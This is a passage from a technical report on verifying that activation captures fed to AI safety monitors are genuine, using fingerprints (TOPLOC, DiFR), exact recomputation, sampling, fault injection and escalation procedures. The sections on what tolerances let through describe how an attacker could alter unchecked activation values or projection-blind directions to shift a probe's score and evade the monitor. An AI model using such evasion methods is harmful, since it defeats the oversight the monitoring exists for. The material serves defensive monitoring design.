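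### TOPLOC and the 128 largest values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. It lets a customer check that a provider ran the advertised model, and it tolerates rounding by checking only the largest activations.

Large values are more stable than small ones when activations are recomputed. The group compared the original and recomputed activations at the 2,048th reply token in 2,000 conversations. The exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values in each vector and 91.5% of all 4,096. Some of the worst mismatches came from large numbers that cancelled to exactly zero in one run but not in the other.

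Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations from the last layer and makes a fingerprint:

1. It finds the 128 values with the largest magnitude, v₁ to v₁₂₈, and their positions in the vector, i₁ to i₁₂₈.
2. It finds a number m that gives each of these positions a different remainder on division.
3. It fits a polynomial P of degree 127 such that P(iⱼ mod m) = vⱼ for every j. The calculation treats the values as integers and uses modular arithmetic, so it involves no rounding.
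4. It stores m and the polynomial's 128 coefficients.

At two bytes each, these numbers take 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing the full vectors for 32 tokens would take 262,144 bytes. With the polynomial, the provider doesn't have to store the positions, which would triple the size.

The customer recomputes the activations, finds their 128 largest values and evaluates P at those positions. If a position was also among the provider's 128, P returns the provider's value. Otherwise, it returns an essentially arbitrary number. The customer then compares each pair of values. In bfloat16, a value has an exponent and a 7-bit mantissa, which holds its digits. The fingerprint passes if

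- at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ, and
- among the values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by at most 10 on average, with a median of at most 8.

Ong and colleagues tested this on three models with eight to ten billion parameters, and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in some comparisons.

| Difference between the two runs | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
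| Attention software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

All the honest runs passed and all the altered ones failed, but the group chose the thresholds after examining the honest runs, so the lack of false alarms needs to be confirmed on new data. The alterations were also fairly obvious. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt or a little extra training would be much harder to detect, and that the margin is thin when a provider uses 8-bit arithmetic instead of bfloat16.

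Producing the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking took 81 milliseconds.

### DiFR's random projections

Karvonen and colleagues compress the whole vector instead of selecting its largest values. Their method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the provider's vector x and the auditor's recomputed vector x̂ by the same random matrix Q:

f = Qx and f̂ = Qx̂.

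Q has k rows, where k might be 8, so a vector of 4,096 values becomes a fingerprint of 8 numbers. The auditor then computes the distance

d = ‖f − f̂‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Random projections roughly preserve distances between vectors, so a small d suggests that x and x̂ were close. The auditor averages d over several tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

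The group generated roughly a million tokens in each of nine configurations for three models. Some runs were honest but used different GPUs or parallel layouts, while others secretly used compressed weights or a compressed attention cache (the stored keys and values). The group measured detection by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens. On a stricter version of the score, which counts only false-alarm rates below 1%, it scored 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four.

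An 8-bit attention cache is harder to detect. The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect it with a strict AUC of at least 0.999.

| Model and provider's GPU | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 7.25 | 32 |

The auditor used an H200 in every case, so the last row shows the overhead of checking on a different type of GPU. The other figures are below one byte because the provider can skip most tokens.

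The threshold depends on which runs the auditor counts as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to the Hugging Face library changed the model's choice of tokens about as much as compressing the attention cache did. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from the honest group for this model because a threshold loose enough to accept them would also have accepted the compressed cache. An operator who uses many types of hardware and software also has to choose between excluding some legitimate setups and loosening the threshold, which risks accepting changes such as cache compression.

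The paper's other method, Token-DiFR, helps to show which model wrote the reply. A language model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. One common way of choosing a token adds random noise g, scaled by a temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total, ℓ + Tg. If the auditor knows the seed that generated the noise, it can repeat this choice. It then measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest one:

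δ = (highest total) − (recorded token's total).

More than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, which gives δ = 0. An intruder's altered model would often choose other tokens, and the differences would add up over a long reply. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens but needed 1,000–5,000 to detect the compressed cache. The only extra data it requires from the accelerator is the seed, so a monitor could use it alongside a comparison of activations. The seed needs the same protection as the prompt, because an intruder who can choose it after the reply is generated could search for one that fits the reply better.

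A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. When the group tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, two diverged from the reference partly because they used an older template for formatting conversations. A capture system should therefore record the exact token IDs the model received, including any system prompt and formatting, not just the user's text.

### What a tolerance lets through

Both fingerprints work well against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, because the substitution changes nearly every activation. But an attacker who wants to fool a probe can make a much smaller, targeted change.

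TOPLOC's thresholds leave a lot of room for this. A mantissa difference of 10 is equivalent to 4–8% of the value, and 38 of the 128 values can have the wrong exponent. The fingerprint also ignores the vector's other 3,968 values and 31 of every 32 tokens. If a monitor checked its captures only with such a fingerprint, an attacker could freely change the ignored values as long as they stayed smaller than the top 128, even though a linear probe uses all 4,096 values.

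Activation-DiFR's projection uses the whole vector, but a fingerprint of 8 numbers leaves 4,088 directions in which the vector can change without affecting the fingerprint. The provider has to know Q to compute the fingerprint, so an attacker on the provider's host can find those directions. On average, 99.9% of the length of a given probe's weight vector lies in them, so the attacker can change the probe's score almost at will. The auditor can prevent this by choosing Q only after the host has committed to the full vector.

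These weaknesses come from compression, which a monitor often doesn't need. If the monitor has the full capture, the auditor can compare every value. For a linear probe with weight vector w, the change in one token's score is then at most

|w · x − w · x̂| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x − x̂‖.

Suppose w has length 1, the activation vector has length 100, and the auditor accepts differences of up to 1%. An attacker can then move the score by as much as 1. Rounding errors of the same total size would usually move it far less, because they don't point in any particular direction. In a vector of 4,096 values, a random change of length 1 moves the score by about 1/√4,096, or roughly 0.016.

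The auditor should therefore compare the probe's scores as well as the vectors, with a separate, much tighter tolerance for the scores. If the monitor averages over many tokens, the auditor should compare the averages too, since an attacker's changes add up while rounding errors partly cancel.

Whether a change of 1 matters depends on how close the original score was to the threshold. Neither *TOPLOC* nor *DiFR* reports how much its tolerance could move a probe's score, and it appears that no one has measured this. An operator could do so fairly easily by recomputing a few thousand honest captures and recording how the scores vary.

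### Changes that a last-layer fingerprint can miss

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *TensorCommitments* that TOPLOC misses "slow-burn" changes, such as noise in an early layer, small edits to the weights, or a swapped name or adjective in the prompt. These can alter the reply while leaving the largest activations in the last layer almost unchanged. In tests with 100 attacks, TOPLOC's detection accuracy was 82.59%, compared with 96.02% for their own method.

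This is compatible with TOPLOC's perfect results, because Ong and colleagues tested larger changes and acknowledged that subtle ones would be harder to detect. The exact figures are less convincing, because the *TensorCommitments* comparison also reports 0% detection accuracy for checking the last layer's complete activations, a method the paper elsewhere describes as a high-accuracy upper bound. A complete vector contains everything in TOPLOC's fingerprint, so checking it should detect at least as much. The comparison needs to be repeated independently.

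For a capture taken after layer 16, the auditor should compare the vector at layer 16. This weakens the objection, because the vector has not yet passed through later layers that could hide an earlier change. But the comparison doesn't cover layers 17 to 32, so an auditor who also wants to check how the model produced its reply needs a second comparison at the end.

TensorCommitments lets an auditor check activations without rerunning the whole model. The provider represents the activations from every block as a polynomial in several variables and publishes a short commitment to it. The auditor chooses some entries, and the provider proves that they belong to the committed activations. The auditor can then recompute a chosen entry from its inputs and the public weights and check that the two values match within a tolerance. Computing an entry in a matrix product takes only one row of inputs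 and one column of weights, so the auditor doesn't need a GPU. Checking took 12 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the provider's extra work added 0.97% to the running time.

The commitment alone only fixes the values. Baser and colleagues state that it doesn't establish where they came from, and their threat model includes a provider that commits consistently to a false run. Any evidence of origin comes from the recomputed entries. If the auditor selects a false layer with probability q, a fraction r of its entries are wrong, and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of detection is

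q × [1 − (1 − r)ᵏ].

With q = 0.5, r = 1% and k = 100, this is about 32%. An attacker who changes only a few values in one layer would usually escape a single check. The method also needs a trusted party to create its public parameters, because anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create them could forge proofs.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya takes the second approach and reproduces the rounding exactly. Most GPU kernels are deterministic and give the same bits each time if they add the same numbers in the same order. The exceptions use atomic additions, in which threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In Cankaya's tests, atomic additions appeared only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as small integers. For Qwen3 8B, switching to another kernel removed the randomness.

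To repeat a run exactly, an auditor needs a log of

- the GPU model,
- the exact weights, in the number format used,
- the parallel layout, separately for prefill and decode,
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels, and
- the batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change, so the main addition is one integer per pass. If the engine processes prompts and replies in the same pass, the log also needs to record each request's stage and text length. For activation captures, it should also list the active hooks.

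When Cankaya kept all these conditions the same, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different physical cards. H100s and H200s also matched each other, but A100s and H100s did not. The text of other requests in the batch never affected the results, so an auditor may need to know only how many other requests there were. Karvonen and colleagues warn that mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some parts of the network, can behave differently because other requests may affect which ones it uses. For those models, recording whole batches would be safer.

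Exact recomputation removes the error tolerance that an attacker could exploit. The auditor can compare a recomputed hash with the one in the integrity record, and the check fails if even a single bit was altered. This works even if the host has since deleted the capture.

Exact recomputation can also expose a request that the host secretly added to a batch, since the extra request often changes the rounding of the others. A tolerant comparison on another type of GPU can't do this, because the effect is no larger than the normal difference between the two GPUs. Exact recomputation can miss the extra request too, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, and batch size had no effect for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

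However, the auditor has to copy the original run closely. Processing a finished reply in parallel on a GPU would change the order of the additions, so the auditor can't use this faster method, as a tolerant check can. The auditor also needs the same type of GPU as the original run, or software that imitates it.

Cankaya wrote such an emulator, which runs on ordinary processors. It copies how each type of GPU groups and cuts off digits, and uses tables of measured results for functions the chip approximates. For Qwen3-4B, it exactly reproduced the MLP block's results from four types of GPU. It also matched all 71 million values in an attention block on 4,000 tokens, and complete runs of the model on 32 and 250 tokens. In a test, an H100 gave the same results in confidential mode as in normal mode.

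The main exception was a family of undocumented NVIDIA kernels that the H100 sometimes uses for short texts. With 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one matrix product differed. The emulator also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models, or chips from other manufacturers.

With vLLM, Cankaya compared only the probabilities of output tokens, and took intermediate activations from the simpler Hugging Face library. No one has yet shown an exact match for activations that a capture library has copied out of a busy serving engine, though one is plausible. A laboratory with uniform hardware and good logs could test this on its own systems, but an auditor comparing many different systems will probably still need a tolerance.

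### How many captures to check

Random checks of captures follow the same formula as memory challenges. If a fraction p of captures are false, n checks will find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of captures are faulty, a random sample of 3,000 has a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, of including at least one faulty capture. The total number of captures hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

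| Share of captures that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Sampling is therefore good at finding a persistent bug or a host that cheats regularly, but poor at finding a single hidden request. If an attacker replaces one capture out of a million, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of including it. The auditor can improve the odds by always checking certain conversations, such as those from a suspicious account. It has to choose them using something the host doesn't control, such as the gateway's copy of the text. The monitor's scores are a poor guide because the false capture will have made the conversation look harmless.

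The formula assumes that the auditor draws each capture independently. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 samples would detect a 0.1% fault rate with 96% probability, but the cost estimate behind this figure uses 50 batches of 64 requests. If an attacker falsified every request in only one batch out of 1,000, the auditor would effectively have only 50 samples, and the chance of detection would fall to about 5%.

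The formula also assumes that each check gives the right answer. If a tolerant comparison detects only half of the false captures it examines, the auditor needs about twice as many checks. False alarms are a larger problem. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Karvonen and colleagues use for most of their results, 3,000 checks on genuine captures would produce about 30 alarms. If 0.1% of captures were false, a sample of that size would contain only about three of them. An auditor who checks individual captures needs a much lower false-alarm rate, which is another advantage of exact recomputation.

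The checks require a modest amount of computation. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks need about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and conversations of 6,000 tokens. Finishing them in a day would take three large server processors, or about 30 if they have to emulate a GPU's rounding. Ten times as many checks on conversations of 100,000 tokens would take thousands of processors.

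### Keeping the claimed answer from the recomputing machine

Recomputing an activation is not a valid test if the machine doing it can copy the captured vector. If an auditor sends a server both the tokens and the captured vector and asks whether they match, a compromised server can report a match without running the model. A bug can have the same result if, for example, a program looks for a saved vector before computing a new one, finds the host's capture and compares it with itself.

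To prevent this, the auditor gives the recomputing machine only the tokens, the weights and the settings of the original run. The machine returns its own vector, or only a hash if the check is exact. It has no realistic chance of guessing 4,096 values without doing the calculation. A separate program compares the machine's result with the claimed one. This program never runs the model, so it can be short enough for people to inspect line by line.

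The auditor has to withhold the claimed hash and any fingerprint along with the vector, since the machine could repeat them instead of recomputing the activations. The auditor also has to keep the machine from getting them elsewhere, for instance from storage it shares with the host. The text is harder to withhold because the machine needs every token up to the position it is checking, though not the later ones.

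Some published designs already separate these jobs. Rinberg and colleagues propose a verification server that has its own isolated hardware and software and replays the main servers' work. In Cankaya's working paper on AI agreements, powerful machines do the heavy recomputation, while small, simple devices do the hashing and comparison.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a host show that it ran the declared model without revealing the weights or the conversation, and without anyone rerunning the model. Such proofs still take far too long for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. Another, zkLLM, needs 986 seconds to prepare a commitment and 803 seconds to produce a proof for one forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter version. At those speeds, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days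 for the commitments and 19 for the proofs. Ong and colleagues list the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Baser and colleagues also give it as the proving time and put checking at about four seconds. Cankaya's working paper keeps such proofs as a second option in case they become practical. An auditor using them would not need the weights but would still need an independent record of the conversations.

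## Testing the system and responding to failed checks

A check that never runs looks the same from outside as one that always passes. The simplest way for an operator to tell them apart is to corrupt captures on purpose and see which checks fail.

### An acceptance test for the whole route

The operator first sends a few thousand untouched captures through the system, all of which should pass. It then introduces one fault at a time, using the production model, hooks and load. The table assumes the record format described earlier, in which a MAC covers the labels and the Merkle root.

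| Deliberate fault | Check that should fail | Likely problem if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one bit of a vector after hashing | Comparison of roots | The monitor hashes a different copy from the one the probe reads, or ignores the result |
| Drop a record | Counter, or the closing total if the record was the last | The monitor doesn't track the sequence, or accepts a session without a closing record |
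| Swap the labels of two records | MAC | The MAC covers only the activations |
| Resend a record from last week | Nonce | The monitor accepts any record with a valid MAC |
| Change the layer number from 16 to 17 before computing the MAC | Comparison with the layer the probe expects | The monitor never reads the labels it has verified |
| Load a different model version | Comparison of model hashes | The version label comes from a settings file, not from the loaded weights |

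A test passes only if the monitor also keeps the bad capture away from the probe and an alert reaches someone.

A second round of tests introduces faults that the hash can't catch. The operator flips a bit before hashing, moves the hook to layer 17 while leaving the label at layer 16, and runs one request with capture switched off. Only recomputation should catch the first two faults, and only the gateway's independent count should catch the third. If the hash appears to catch the bit flip, the capture code is hashing at a different point than its designers intended.

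In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) ran a small test of this kind on matrix products. They checked a claimed product C = AB by comparing A(BX) with CX for a few random vectors X, which takes much less computation than recomputing AB. They set the tolerance at three times the largest discrepancy they measured in correct runs. Flipping one bit in a correct product raised the discrepancy from 0.00031 to 0.0020, above the tolerance of 0.00061. The system rejected the product, recomputed it and accepted the new result.

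Flipping one bit is a good way to test a hash but a poor way to test recomputation with a tolerance. Flipping the lowest bit of a bfloat16 value changes it by less than 1%, and an honest run on another type of GPU might differ by as much. Real hardware faults often change more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes over three million simulator hours of faults in a GPU's circuits, in which single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. It also counts results that became zero, infinite or not a number. The operator should test all of these kinds of error, and record the smallest change that recomputation catches and how far that change moves the probe's score.

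The operator should repeat the test after every software update, since an update can disconnect a hook without raising an error. The code that introduces the faults would be useful to an attacker, so it shouldn't stay on production servers.

### Diagnosing a failed check

When a check fails in production, the monitor should save the bytes, the record and the accelerator's serial number before it requests another copy. Otherwise, a successful retry would leave nothing to investigate. The next step is to look for a pattern.

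| Cause | Typical pattern | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer error | One chunk of one capture has the wrong hash, and the MAC is valid | A second copy matches the root |
| Format change after an update | Every capture from the updated servers fails, starting at the same moment | The captures pass when the monitor uses the new format |
| Dropped record | The counter has a gap, and the records around it are valid | The capture library logged a drop at that time |
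| Silent arithmetic error | The hash and MAC pass, recomputation fails, and the failures come from one accelerator | Other accelerators agree with each other and disagree with that one |
| Tampering | Any of the above | Evidence from outside the host |

The size of a mismatch is a poor guide to its cause. Alpay and Başaran also ran their check on a product computed in an 8-bit format, with the tolerance still set for 16-bit arithmetic. The discrepancy was 0.0016, close to the 0.0020 from the flipped bit. An auditor with only those two numbers couldn't tell which came from a harmless change of settings. Timing helps more, because an update causes mismatches on many servers at once.

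### Silent arithmetic errors

Sometimes a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. If this happens during the model's forward pass, the capture code copies the wrong value accurately, so the hash and MAC are valid. The capture is genuine in the sense that the model went on to use that value. But recomputation fails, because a healthy accelerator produces a different vector from the same text.

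Meta (2025), in an account of how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of about one per million for random bit flips. The newest figures for accelerators come from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the failures that Meta had to fix when it began training on AMD's chips.

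These rates come mostly from training. Inference uses the same chips, but the published figures don't show how often a fault would alter a captured layer.

All 18 incidents came from permanently damaged chips, yet the errors appeared only occasionally. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication that should have returned −8.58 × 10²⁰ but sometimes returned almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The estimated error rate was two in a billion.

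*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices because many faults appear only with particular inputs. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal. Testing new hardware wouldn't have been enough, because only a quarter of the faults appeared before deployment and 40% appeared after about a year.

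Some of these GPUs failed every time they reran the work that had exposed the fault, while others failed only once in 100 million attempts. A clean rerun on the suspect GPU doesn't show that it's sound. Repeating the calculation on one device can also miss a fault that occurs every time. When Alpay and Başaran injected such a fault, repeated runs all gave the same wrong answer. It's better to replay the logged batch on several accelerators of the same type and compare hashes.

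ByteDance's diagnosis system replays a training job on two groups of machines with identical data and hashes the values that pass between groups of layers. This adds about 3% to the running time. Engineers remove the group that differs, restart the job within an hour and look for the defective GPU afterwards. Hashing more often locates the fault more precisely but soon becomes too slow. In tests, hashing after every layer added 36.6% to the running time, and hashing after every kernel added 683.9%. Heavy instrumentation also made two defective GPUs fail less often, apparently by changing the timing of their work, so an investigator who switches on extra hooks to find a fault may hide it.

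Checking for unusually large activations catches only some silent errors. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that flipped bits in two small models during training. Errors in the MLP block or the attention values produced abnormal magnitudes in the residual stream. Errors in the attention queries and keys mostly didn't, although they did the most lasting damage to training. To catch these errors, the researchers compute the queries and keys twice and compare 128-bit fingerprints of the results. The complete system, which also protects other parts of training, added 1.65–6.76% to the running time.

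### How many false alarms to expect

A server that captures three layers at 5,000 tokens a second produces

3 × 5,000 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 billion records a day.

If one record in a billion fails its check for an innocent reason, the monitor will raise about 1.3 false alarms a day, or 473 a year. A company with 1,000 such servers would get about 1,300 a day. If a real attack caused one alarm a year on a given server, only about one in 474 of that server's alarms would be real.

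One in a billion is a plausible rate for old-fashioned storage errors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, which wrote about 97 petabytes and found 128 MB corrupted, or roughly 1.2 bytes in a billion. CERN counted 500 errors, an average of about 256 KB each if they account for all the damage. With storage like that, the 21 terabytes of captures that the server produces each day would have one error about every nine days, spoiling some 16 neighbouring vectors each time. Because one error can spoil several records, the operator should count incidents as well as failed records.

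Retrying removes nearly all random transfer errors. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, an attempt and its retry would both fail about once in two million years on this server. A second failure therefore almost certainly has a lasting cause, such as a bad memory cell, a bug or an attacker. The monitor should still log the first failure, because an attacker could tamper with a capture once and then leave the retry alone.

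*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) identifies two sources of false alarms in arithmetic checks: a tolerance that ordinary rounding can exceed, and faults in the checking code or hardware. Comparing hashes avoids the first source because it requires no tolerance, but recomputation with a tolerance does not avoid it. At the 1% false-alarm rate common in published tests, checking every record would produce 13 million false alarms a day, which is one more reason to recompute only a sample.

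### When nobody can tell a fault from an attack

A failed hash could come from a cosmic ray, a software bug or an attempt to cheat, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in his MIRI working paper on AI agreements between rival states. If a government can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, the checks won't deter it from cheating. But if its rival treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

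A government caught with a false activation could blame a defective GPU. Silent arithmetic errors make this excuse more believable, and a thousand clean reruns on that GPU wouldn't disprove it.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance on a procedure that escalates through levels of disclosure and investigation until it establishes either technical error or malice. He doesn't set out the steps, because he considers them partly political. For activation captures, they might be:

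1. The owner resends the capture, and both sides hash it again.
2. Machines that each side trusts recompute the vector from the recorded conversation.
3. The owner discloses the accelerator's fault history and the records on either side of the failure.
4. Inspectors from both sides remove the accelerator and test it together.

Each step would need a deadline and an agreed consequence for missing it, or the owner could delay indefinitely. Even the last step may be inconclusive if the fault appears only once in 100 million attempts, so the procedure also needs a rule for cases that stay unresolved.

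In the working paper, the owner fails the challenge outright if it can't produce data that match an earlier hash, but the parties investigate if recomputation gives a different answer or the two sides' machines get different results. Cankaya also wants an agreed limit on faults, because a device that fails on purpose can leak one bit of secret information each time it fails.

A similar limit could apply to captures. At 1.3 innocent failures a day, a server would average 39 a month. If failures were independent, it would exceed a limit of 60 less than once in 1,000 months. A cheat could hide about 20 extra failures a month under that limit, but with three records per token, these would cover only about seven tokens. If innocent failures came in clusters, the limit would have to be higher, and a cheat could hide more.

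Which requests fail is also evidence. Suppose a text classifier flags 1% of requests as suspicious, and four of ten unexplained failures fall on those requests. If failures struck requests at random, the chance of exactly four would be about two in a million. This wouldn't quite prove tampering, because some faults depend on the input and a defective chip might fail on unusual text, but it would be a good reason to move to the next step.

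### Acting before or after verification

The monitor can verify a capture before it acts or afterwards. When verification fails, the operator can stop the model or let it continue.

| Choice | Delay | Availability | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify before acting | Milliseconds for a hash, much longer for recomputation | A failed check holds up the request | Slow checks tempt the operator to switch them off |
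| Verify afterwards | None | No effect | The monitor acts on a false capture, or misses harm that nobody can undo |
| Stop when captures fail | Until a retry succeeds or staff intervene | Anyone who can break captures can stop the service | Users lose access because of harmless faults |
| Continue when captures fail | None | No effect | Anyone who can break captures can avoid the monitor |

For most systems, it makes sense to check hashes, MACs and labels before acting and to recompute a sample later. Lei and colleagues divide the work similarly. A lightweight check runs alongside training and saves just enough data for the GPU to repeat any suspicious calculation when idle. This slowed training by only 0.86%. The developer can also adjust the timing to the risk of the action. A chatbot's reply might go out while checks are running, but an agent's command to delete files or send money should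 wait until they pass.

When a check fails, the operator could hold only the affected request, retry the capture and, if the retry fails, send the conversation to a slower monitor that reads text. Stopping the whole server each time would be excessive, because if each of the 1.3 daily false alarms took it offline for an hour, it would be unavailable about 5% of the time. The capture library's policy has to match the operator's choice, so a system that must not run unmonitored shouldn't use the best-effort policy that Yu and colleagues offer in DMI-Lib.

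When failures repeat, *Syndrome Decoding* suggests comparing each device's fault rate with the fleet average and removing any device that stands out. For training jobs, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes removing a whole group of about eight machines when only one or two are likely to be faulty, because finding the faulty ones first would take too long. If failures suddenly appear across many servers, an update is the most likely cause, and the operator should roll it back before replacing any hardware.

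### Keeping and deleting captures

An investigator can only diagnose failures from data that still exist, but captures take up a lot of space. Keeping activations from three layers for 30 days at 5,000 tokens a second would take about 640 TB per server, while the token IDs would take about 52 GB. An operator who can reproduce activations exactly could keep only the tokens, run settings and integrity records, and delete most captures within days. Without exact recomputation, deleting the captures also removes the evidence needed to judge a small mismatch. Captures that failed a check are worth keeping until someone has explained the failure.

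Activations need as much protection as the conversation they came from. In a typical language model, each activation vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Someone with the weights and a vector for every token could try each entry in the vocabulary as the first token until the activations matched, then do the same for the second. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt would take at most 128 million attempts. At 50,000 tokens a second, that's about 43 minutes. Rounding would complicate the matching but probably wouldn't prevent it.

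The operator should therefore encrypt stored captures, restrict who can read them and set a date for deletion. Using a separate encryption key for each day makes deletion easier, because destroying a day's key leaves every copy of that day's captures unreadable, including backups. An outside auditor can often work from hashes alone, as in Cankaya's design. The auditor and the owner then have to agree on how long the owner must keep the data, since an early deletion would otherwise look like a failed challenge.

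### Minimum designs for three users

The designs below combine methods from this and earlier sections. A developer could build the first today. The parts for the second exist, but no one seems to have combined them for activation monitoring. The third depends on equipment still in development.

| | Developer guarding against faults | External auditor on the developer's machines | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
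| Capture | A few layers, copied inside the recorded graph | The same, in a confidential virtual machine running approved code | Full captures stay in the data centre, and only hashes leave |
| Unchanged bytes and labels | A hash over the data and labels, checked before use | A signature whose key appears in the attestation report | Matching hashes from several devices with different suppliers |
| Freshness | Counters and a session number | Counters and the auditor's own nonce | Fresh random challenges, and hashes that each side timestamps on arrival |
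| Completeness | Counters, closing totals and a log of drops | Comparison with a gateway log that the host can't change | Taps on every link out of the building, with guards and inspections |
| Origin | Daily recomputation of a small sample on other accelerators | Recomputation of captures that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to them | Recomputation on machines that each side trusts, with matching results |
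| After a failed check | Retry, hold the request, and remove accelerators that fail repeatedly | Preserve the evidence and require an explanation by a deadline | An agreed escalation procedure and a limit on unexplained faults |
| Retention | Days for most captures, longer for failures | The developer keeps encrypted captures until the audit ends | The owner keeps the data for an agreed period, and the other side keeps the hashes |
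| Main remaining weakness | An intruder with administrator rights | A developer who physically tampers with the server | Hidden links, shared flaws in the devices, and disputes over the cause of a failure |
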